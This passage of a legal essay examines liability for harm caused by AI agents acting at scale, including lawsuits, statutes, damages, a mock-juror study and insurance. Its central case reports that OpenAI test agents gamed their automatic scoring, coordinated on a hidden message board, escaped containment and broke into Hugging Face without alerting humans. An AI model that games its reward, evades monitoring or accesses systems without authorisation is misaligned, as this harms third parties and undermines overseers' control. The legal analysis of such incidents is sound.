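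This would spare many claimants the search for an expert witness, which can be difficult because people who understand the most advanced models often work for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access. Claimants would also need help with causation, since they have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible, as Judge Guido Calabresi was in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

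Like vicarious liability, the new duty would cover the retailer's $40,000 only if the agent had invented purchases, not if it had merely misread dates. Whether the duty would cover the outage is less certain. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a model kept accessing someone's database and forced the owner to spend money on protection, a court would have to borrow from the anti-hacking statute to create a duty. The retailer has a stronger case because its website stopped working, so a court could borrow from trespass to chattels instead.

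Volume also affects what counts as a malfunction. One false request among 40,000 is the kind of error any system makes, and a jury should not infer carelessness from it. The same misreading in 800 requests is much better evidence that the developer or the system provider failed to run an obvious test. But 800 unrelated mistakes could reflect an error rate that the provider had disclosed and the claims firm had accepted, in which case the firm's decision to file 40,000 requests would be the more natural basis for liability.

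## Hundreds of agents at once: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The attack has become the leading test of who is responsible for what agents do at machine scale. In the refund example, the claims firm, the system provider and the model developer can each blame the others. OpenAI could not do this because it had trained the models, built the agents and set them to work.

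### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. Some of the test problems may have been impossible to solve, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Those counts come from Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI requested the investigation and limited it to those seven days, so it does not cover the warning signs from the preceding weeks.

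The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. According to their written reasoning, their most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

According to California, the attack lasted about two and a half days. The Record reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, an average of almost five a minute over that period. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* describes further victims.

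Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An operator will struggle to argue that its monitoring was adequate if it learns of its agents' attack after the victim has announced it.

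### One company in every role

OpenAI was the developer, system provider and operator, and its own staff gave the agents their task. It therefore cannot claim that a customer misused its model or that a supplier hid a flaw in it, so the usual dispute over who in the chain is liable does not arise. Product liability is a poor fit because nobody sold the agents, but negligence and several other claims remain.

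California's AB 316 also stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. The company could still blame parties outside the chain, such as the makers of any software whose flaws the agents exploited, or weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. That might reduce what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, but there would still be no other operator for the court to hold responsible. The main disputes are about what OpenAI knew, how careful it was and who is entitled to sue.

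### Public nuisance

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His lawsuit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition.

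Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and so interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have caused or helped cause it. A polluting factory is a typical example.

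Nuisance law fits harm spread over many acts because the court judges the resulting condition as a whole. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the Supreme Court of California upheld an order that barred gang members from gathering in public in a small part of San Jose. Standing on a street together is not wrongful in itself, but the gang's conduct as a whole had made residents' lives miserable.

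It also suits harm spread over many victims. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger. The local governments that sued did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall, although a victim suing alone for negligence would have had to.

California's case is harder because the July attack directly harmed only a few companies, so Bonta relies on the danger to everyone else. He argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also cites other intrusions. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian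 government websites among the targets, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

Old cases about explosives partly support this argument. In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), New York's highest court held that stored gunpowder could be a nuisance however carefully its owner kept it, depending on the place, the quantity and the surroundings. But that gunpowder had already exploded and damaged a neighbour's buildings, and a judge may hesitate to call a testing programme a nuisance mainly because of what it might do next.

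Courts also worry that nuisance could become a claim against any business whose activities have bad effects. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it refused to extend nuisance to the sale of lawful products. OpenAI is in a weaker position than a drug company on this point because California objects to what OpenAI did with its own agents. That is closer to a factory emitting smoke than to a company selling a product that somebody else later misused.

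A successful nuisance claim would mainly protect future victims. The state can obtain an order to end the dangerous condition, and sometimes money to clean it up, but not damages for Hugging Face. A private victim can sue for public nuisance only if its injury differs in kind from everyone else's. The Manhattan delicatessen in *532 Madison Avenue* also failed on this ground, because hundreds of other businesses had lost income in the same way. Hugging Face could probably meet this requirement, since most of the public has only been put at risk.

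### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A claimant needs to prove only one of these and does not have to be a competitor. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but many weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

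Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. For this part of his case, he would have to prove what OpenAI promised and that its practice fell short, but not how the agents behaved on any particular day.

The state wants an injunction, the profits OpenAI made from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state is also asking the court to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The law does not provide for ordinary damages, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the full cost of responding to the attack.

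### What OpenAI could foresee

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave destructively, deliberately tested them without the usual safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped.

OpenAI's own technical report supports the last allegation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and the tests continued after an alert in June. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a response sooner.

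These warnings are the strongest part of the state's argument. Under the distinction drawn by IMDA's working group in Singapore, OpenAI had to foresee the type of harm but not how it happened. Anyone who sets agents to practise hacking and then sees them reach the internet can foresee that they may break into somebody's computers. It should not matter that nobody could have predicted the target would be Hugging Face.

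Bonta also relies on OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is good evidence of a continuing danger, which the nuisance claim requires. It is evidence of foreseeability only to the extent that OpenAI knew about those incidents before July.

The missing safeguards are less damning than they sound, because a developer that wants to know how well its model can hack has to let it try. Punishing such tests could leave everyone knowing less about the danger. But because the developer removed the safeguards on purpose, it owes more care in containing and watching the agents.

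OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence against liability, because *The T.J. Hooper* established that a whole industry can be careless, and OpenAI can hardly call the problem a surprise if every lab had identified it. The company also points out that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may matter more when a judge considers an injunction, since there is less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

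### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued before the state did, filing its case in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said Hugging Face was the obvious claimant but was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons".

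LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking statute, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. The statute lets the owner of the computer or data sue for damages. LASST owns neither, so it relies on the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the alleged hacking was an unlawful business practice. It seeks injunctions and legal fees, but no damages.

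A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. LASST's claimed loss is dozens of hours of staff time, which it spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of on other projects. This claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the Supreme Court of California held that an organisation can sue if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that it does not spend the time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI may answer that LASST exists to give public briefings.

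Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" will be harder. LASST cites AB 316, but that statute only removes a defence and does not establish that OpenAI's staff had the required knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Staff who overlook an alert through carelessness do not meet that definition.

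LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and that the agents then quickly built a new message board. If the staff understood what the agents had been doing with that system, restarting the tests looks much more like wilful blindness than missing an alert does.

The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness as its claim. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, including through its agents. If the agents broke in again without anyone at OpenAI knowing, the company could argue it had obeyed the order. An order to monitor the agents and stop a test after an alert would be easier to enforce.

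OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Both it and the state's case are at an early stage, and their allegations are unproved.

### Why the federal hacking law may not apply

If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, prosecutors would probably have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its main provision punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in part of the statute to exclude people who access a computer by mistake or carelessness.

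The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that a court might treat the agents as tools and OpenAI as the person using them. Prosecutors would still have to show intent. A company can commit a federal crime through an employee acting within the scope of the job, so they would look for an employee who meant to get into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's researchers chose to run the tests, but no evidence has emerged that any of them chose the target.

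The agents did choose it, and LASST, citing METR's report, alleges that some of them described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If a human hacker had written those words in an email, they would be powerful evidence of a guilty mind. But the statute has no rule that attributes a program's reasoning to its owner, and a judge would be reluctant to invent one because criminal statutes must give fair warning of what they forbid.

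Paul Ohm, the law professor who objects to fixed penalties per victim, described this gap to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he thought hacking laws could be limited in some cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could still hold companies to account.

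LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also proposed changing the law so that victims could sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking statute. A bill from two senators would extend the statute to these companies. Victims can already bring some claims under it, as Amazon did, but they have to prove a violation, so intent is a problem in civil court too. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death, which would cover an attack on a hospital but not the one on Hugging Face.

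Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, warns of a wider gap in which nobody may be liable. A negligence claim fails if the developer took reasonable care, or if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. In either case the victim has no one to sue, because the agent cannot be a defendant. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

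### Claims that need no intent

Several civil claims avoid the problem of intent, although each has some other obstacle.

| Claim | State of mind required | Who can sue | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking statute | Intent | Prosecutors and some victims | Nobody at OpenAI chose the target |
| California hacking statute | Knowledge | Prosecutors and owners of the computers or data | Proving what OpenAI's staff knew |
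| Trespass to chattels | Intent to interfere with the property | Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI chose the target |
| Negligence | None | Hugging Face | The loss may be purely financial |
| Public nuisance | No intent to harm | The state, and victims with a special injury | Most of the harm to the public is only a risk |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | None | Public authorities and, in California, anyone who lost money or property | It gives victims little or no compensation |

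Trespass to chattels is much less useful to Hugging Face than to the retailer, because no one at OpenAI meant to send anything to Hugging Face. The claims firm meant to send requests to the retailer's website and is responsible for overloading it, so the tort could help the retailer recover the cost of its outage.

Negligence is Hugging Face's best route to compensation. Weil's gap is not very wide in this case, because OpenAI had obvious precautions available, including stopping the tests after the June alert. It would be wider if agents escaped from a developer that had watched them closely and acted on every warning. The economic loss rule is the greater obstacle, because Hugging Face's costs probably come mostly from investigating and repairing the breach. If courts allowed claims by the targets of an agent's acts, Hugging Face would easily qualify.

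The Federal Trade Commission has already acted against companies that did not intend a break-in. After hackers repeatedly got into the hotel company Wyndham's computers, the commission sued it for lax security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the commission could treat such failures as an unfair practice. OpenAI is closer to the harm than Wyndham was, because its own agents did the hacking.

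So Weil's warning is too pessimistic if it means that no law applies to OpenAI. It is more accurate about Hugging Face's chances of compensation, because public authorities hold most of the claims that are easiest to prove, and it is uncertain whether the claims that lead to damages would succeed.

### What the number of agents changed

The number of agents made the attack more likely to succeed. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. One agent found a way to obtain Hugging Face's files, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. Suppose each agent, working independently, had a one-in-500 chance of finding such a method. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would find it is about 91%. Because the agents could communicate,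 one success was enough for all of them. A developer that runs 1,200 agents therefore has to plan for one of them succeeding. The harm is easier to foresee than it would be with a single agent, and failing to contain it is harder to excuse.

OpenAI also had more chances to notice because there were so many agents. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, or 58 each. A reasonable monitoring system might have missed a lone agent working quietly, but it would probably not have missed that much traffic.

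If OpenAI had used 700 human testers, it could have expected somebody to object, as with the thousand clerks. LASST, citing METR's report, alleges that the agents made no attempt to notify humans. This is evidence for the worry that copies of one model do not check one another as employees sometimes do, so an operator cannot count on the number of agents as a safeguard.

The operator of a single agent would have faced much the same legal claims. One unauthorised entry is enough for a claim under either hacking statute, and OpenAI's promises about monitoring would have been just as misleading. The nuisance claim depends more on the number of incidents and victims than on the number of agents in any one attack. It would have been weaker if the July attack had been the only incident, and a single agent that broke into 80 organisations would support it better than 700 agents that broke into one.

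The penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, the state would collect $2,500 if the court counted the whole attack once, $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents, and $42.5 million if it counted each of 17,000 events. If the court instead counted misleading statements to the public, the number of agents would not affect the penalty.

The defendant would have been the same, because all 700 agents belonged to OpenAI. The case would have been far harder if 700 different firms had each run one agent and the agents had found one another on a public message board. Each firm could have said that its agent contributed almost nothing and that the firm could not have known what the other 699 were doing.

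## Dividing the loss and counting the damages

OpenAI filled every role in the chain, so it has no supplier or customer to share the cost of the Hugging Face attack. The retailer in the refund example may have three defendants. Suppose it overcomes the economic loss rule, and a jury finds the claims firm 60% at fault for the retailer's $100,000 loss, the system provider 25% and the model developer 15%. If all three can pay, the retailer collects $60,000, $25,000 and $15,000 from them, respectively. The rules for dividing the loss become important if the claims firm is bankrupt.

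### When the operator cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The retailer would collect $25,000 from the provider and $15,000 from the developer, and bear the remaining $60,000. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full $100,000 from either of them. Whoever paid could then seek the others' shares from them, which lawyers call contribution, but a claim against a bankrupt firm is worth little.

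Many American states have chosen something in between. Some make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. That would not help the retailer, because the only defendant above the threshold has no money. Other states divide the share that a defendant cannot pay among the remaining parties, usually in proportion to their fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The provider's share would then rise from 25% to 62.5%, and the developer's from 15% to 37.5%.

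| Rule | Provider pays | Developer pays | Retailer collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50% of the fault | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Bankrupt party's share divided in proportion | $62,500 | $37,500 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 |

California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, which are the only kind the retailer has. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets a victim collect full damages from any company liable under it. Under an act that takes effect in January 2027, Colorado courts hearing certain discrimination claims about automated decisions will instead divide fault between developers and deployers according to what each did.

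The usual argument for joint and several liability is that when one liable party is bankrupt, another party that was partly at fault should bear the loss instead of the victim. Machine scale makes this argument stronger because a firm with almost no assets can now do as much damage as a large one. A firm that employs 1,000 clerks at $200 a day pays $200,000 a day in wages, so it probably has some money. An agent that costs five cents a request can do the same day's work for $2,000.

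The objection is that a developer with 15% of the fault would in effect guarantee the debts of customers whose finances it cannot see. It could protect itself by requiring customers to carry insurance, but a small system provider might lose the business to a competitor that does not require it.

Joint and several liability applies only to harm that a court cannot sensibly divide. If the model misread receipts but had nothing to do with the speed of the requests, the developer would be liable for at most the $40,000 in false refunds. The outage is harder to divide when several operators cause it together. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal* (1952), the Supreme Court of Texas let a landowner hold two polluters jointly liable for ruining his lake, though they had acted separately. On that reasoning, if 40 claims firms had crashed the website with 1,000 requests each, the retailer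 could collect the full $60,000 from one of them instead of $1,500 from each. The retailer would still have to prove that the firm it sued had acted wrongfully, which is difficult if 1,000 requests alone would have done no damage.

The retailer's own carelessness can also reduce its award. Suppose the jury found the retailer 10% at fault because its website did not limit the rate of requests. Courts in most states would reduce a $100,000 award by 10%, to $90,000. Maryland and a few other states still follow the rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

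### How mock jurors blamed AI systems

Nguyen and colleagues call these thresholds "liability cliffs", because one percentage point of fault can move a party from paying its share to paying everything, or a victim from a large award to none. They tested whether mock jurors adjust their findings to avoid a cliff, and examined what happens to the blame people want to put on the AI system itself.

The 199 participants, all living in the United States, took part online. Each judged two of four invented accidents, in all of which the victim lost $100,000:

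- A man's fake recordings of a woman's voice, one of them made with an AI tool, helped a scammer convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, added a fast that a friend had suggested, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted the records of a shop that shared his server.

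The study had three rounds. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Before the third round, a randomly chosen third of them learned only rules without cliffs, while the rest learned one rule with a cliff. Everyone saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. The rules with cliffs were contributory negligence, joint and several liability, and a milder version of each. Under the milder versions, a victim with at least 50% of the fault recovered nothing, and a defendant with at least 51% was liable for the whole award.

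In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both accidents gave the AI system some fault at least once. They did so most often in the cases of the novel and the deleted records, where the company behind the system had helped cause the harm. It made little difference how much participants attributed planning or feelings to the AI systems they used in daily life.

When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI system, they often gave its share to someone other than the company. One participant had given the author of the novel 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI system 15%. Without the system as an option, the participant raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. Giving the system's share to the company would have raised the company's to 55%. Where courts deduct the victim's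 share of the fault, the change in the author's share would reduce the author's award from $90,000 to $75,000.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". They found it in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system. The blame went to the victim in 23 of those, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. But some participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this, blame leaked in 26 (27%) of 95 judgments.

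Whether this is a mistake depends on who should be responsible for the AI system. The study's benchmark assigns the system's share to the company that built and ran it. Vicarious liability works in a similar way. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% share of the fault to the employer's 45%, which took the employer over that state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But in the refund example, the party most like an employer is the claims firm, which the study would class as a user. It would therefore be a mistake to shift the agent's blame to the retailer, who is the victim, but not to the claims firm. Joint and several liability could not correct that mistake, because the court deducts the victim's share first.

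The cliffs had little measurable effect. Participants who had learned a rule with a cliff crossed it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Nine of the 10 crossings were in the victim's favour. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they made an outcome on the victim's side of the cliff 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the participants who crossed mentioned the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming a promise about data safety that the description did not contain.

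Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is thin. For the 51% rule, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 14.9, so a considerable effect remains possible. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the judgments started close enough to the cutoff to be a good test. Best and Donohue's earlier study of real verdicts found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar the claim, though other differences between the states might explain that.

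The participants also differed from jurors. All had a university degree and had completed at least 100 online studies, and they decided alone after reading one paragraph, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still an option, so some of the leakage may reflect participants simply changing their minds. Because one company both developed and ran each AI system, the study cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a system provider and a model developer.

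Another result gives reason for caution about figures such as 60%, 25% and 15%. Participants were fairly consistent in assigning more fault to a party that could and should have prevented the harm. But when they described two parties as equally able and obliged to prevent it, they assigned them shares of fault within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Under several liability, a ten-point difference in the bankrupt firm's share would cost the retailer $10,000.

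### A fixed sum for every act

The retailer has to prove what it lost, but some statutes instead give victims a fixed sum for each violation. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a person who receives an unlawful automated call can claim $500 without showing any financial loss. At machine scale, the total can become enormous.

In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, Judge Tallman (2022) and two colleagues on the Ninth Circuit reviewed one of the largest such awards. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, wanted to win back former customers and promoters. Its staff placed the calls at first, but by 2015 it had a system that could make tens of thousands at the push of a button. A jury found that it had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls with prerecorded messages:

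1,850,440 × $500 = $925,220,000

ViSalus argued that the total was unconstitutional even if $500 for one call was not. The judges agreed that this was possible. The Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process of law, and in 1919 the US Supreme Court had said that damages set by statute break this rule if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Tallman applied that test to the total as well as to the sum for each call. He listed seven factors for the trial court to consider, including how persistent the violations were, how culpable the defendant was and whether the violations were merely technical. He also stressed that a total would very rarely fail the test if the sum for each violation passed it, because Congress could have set a cap but had not.

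The argument for a limit is that legislators choose such high sums because few victims sue. Suppose an unwanted call does $5 of harm and only one recipient in 100 sues. A $500 penalty then costs the caller an average of $5 a call, which matches the harm. If a class action collects for every recipient, the same penalty costs the caller a hundred times the harm. The argument against a limit is that the caller chose how many calls to make, and forgiving part of the bill because it was so large would make the millionth call cost less than the first.

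When the case returned to the trial judge, he ordered a claims process in February 2024 but did not settle the constitutional question, according to Klotz (2024) in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*. The judge expected the problem to disappear if 15% or fewer of the class members claimed, since ViSalus would then owe about $139 million, and he said he might return unclaimed money to the company. Klotz, a defence lawyer, objects that the judge never explained why $139 million would be constitutional when $925 million might not be. Returning the money would also make the penalty depend on how many people file claims, which is unrelated to how badly ViSalus behaved.

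The Eighth Circuit has been more willing to reduce an award. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), it approved a reduction from $1.6 billion to $32 million, or about $10 a call. In a consumer case about the drink Joint Juice, a jury found actual losses of $1.49 million, and the claimants asked for $91 million, or $550 a sale. The trial judge awarded $8.3 million, or $50 a sale. Inside Class Actions (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider the award under the *Wakefield* test.

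Most companies settle for far less than the statutory amount. TCPAWorld's *VISION?* (2025) reports that the health company Kaiser paid $10.5 million to a class of 73,327 people, about $143 each, and calls even that unusually expensive.

If a statute gave the retailer $500 for each false refund request, the claims firm would owe $400,000 for one day's 800 requests, ten times what the retailer lost on them. The ratio would be the same for a clerk's single false request, but an agent could make enough requests in one morning to bankrupt the firm. A court might also trace all 800 violations to one careless instruction. Under the *Wakefield* factors, having made a single mistake would help the firm if it had stopped the agent at once, but much less if it had let the agent run again the next day.

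Congress has sometimes capped damages. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a class can recover at most $500,000 or 1% of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less, on top of its actual losses. Caps avoid absurd totals but weaken deterrence at high volume. If the $500,000 cap had applied to ViSalus, the penalty would have been 27 cents a call.

### Eight hundred losses of $50

No statute sets a fixed sum for false refund requests, so 800 retailers that each paid one could claim only $50 apiece. Agents can also cause losses of this size to their own users. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. An operator that knows nobody will sue over such sums has less reason to be careful.

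A class action is the usual American remedy. The judgment binds all 800 retailers unless they opt out. The judge has to find that common questions outweigh individual ones. This is much easier if a shared fault caused the losses, because the retailers can prove once that the agent misread a date format. If the agent made 800 unrelated mistakes, a judge may decide that the case would require 800 small trials.

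Even a combined claim can be too small to be worth bringing. One day's false requests are worth $40,000, which would not pay for the expert witnesses. If the agent ran for a year of 250 working days, the total would be $10 million. If the fault lay in a model that 1,000 claims firms used, the developer would face a class claim for $40 million, or $40,000 per firm, provided that the courts allowed recovery of purely financial loss.

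Arbitration clauses block many class actions. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that courts must enforce agreements in which people promise to bring disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. An exception covers clauses that prevent people from effectively using their rights under a statute. The American Antitrust Institute's *Spring 2026 Class Action Issues Update* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which the Second Circuit applied this exception to a clause that sent a claim against the National Football League to the league's own commissioner. But the exception is narrow. In 2013 the Supreme Court enforced a class waiver against merchants even though the expert evidence they needed would have cost more than any one of them could win.

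These clauses bind only people who agreed to them. The 800 retailers have no contract with the claims firm and could sue it as a class, while the reporter with the eggs might have to arbitrate alone over $31. People bound by such clauses have sometimes put pressure on companies by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, since the company usually has to pay most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers.

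Public authorities can act when nobody else will. An attorney general can sue without any victim's consent, and under *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an arbitration clause between a company and a victim does not stop a federal agency from suing. But agencies have limited staff and choose their cases, and the victims may receive nothing. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the legal route the Federal Trade Commission had used most often to recover consumers' money. For the 800 retailers, a class action is the better prospect if the same fault harmed them all and the total loss is large enough. For users bound by an arbitration clause, public enforcement may be the only realistic option.

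### Contracts between the parties

An indemnity is a promise by one company in the chain to reimburse another for claims by third parties. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the past year. A disclaimer excludes certain promises or types of loss.

Suppose all three companies are solvent and the retailer collects its $100,000 from the claims firm. Without any contract, the firm could recover $25,000 from the system provider and $15,000 from the model developer. If its contract with the provider caps every claim between them at $12,000, the firm ends up paying $73,000 instead of $60,000.

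The retailer signed none of these contracts, so their terms don't bind it. If the provider is liable to the retailer for $25,000, its $12,000 cap doesn't reduce that debt. The European directive also prevents companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. A disclaimer may still have some indirect effect, because if the provider warned the claims firm that the agent invents purchases, a jury might assign more of the fault to the firm for using it anyway.

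Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of loss between developer and deployer to contract law, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate. That is reasonable for two large companies, but a small claims firm generally has to accept a provider's standard terms or buy from another provider with similar ones. Standard terms can also weaken the incentive to fix a model. If every customer has promised to indemnify the developer, it has less reason to spend $1 million correcting a fault, even if nobody else could correct it as cheaply.

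An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay. If the claims firm had promised to cover all of the provider's losses and then gone bankrupt, the provider would have no protection just when joint and several liability might make it pay all the damages.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can provide the money that a small operator lacks. For years, ordinary business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, and insurers paid for some AI-related losses without having charged for them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering 20 years ago, before they excluded such losses and sold separate cyber policies.

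The same change is now under way for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion, CG 40 47, for commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for harm a business does to others. It removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code, so the exclusion would apply to almost any agent built on a language model. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from such policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

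The exclusion would make less difference to the claims firm than it seems. General liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so they would not have paid for false refunds even without the exclusion. The firm might have been able to argue that the outage was covered, since these policies often treat the loss of use of physical equipment as property damage.

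A professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's work, would be more useful for the refunds, but some insurers have gone further in excluding AI from these policies. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It removes coverage for any claim that arises from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

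Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover and are clarifying the wording. Most of their policies pay when a specific security event, such as a break-in, causes the loss. An agent can do damage using access its operator deliberately gave it, so there may be no such event. The claims firm's agent, for example, didn't break into anything to file its requests. If an agent worked as designed but made a costly decision, some insurers may also treat the loss as outside cyber cover.

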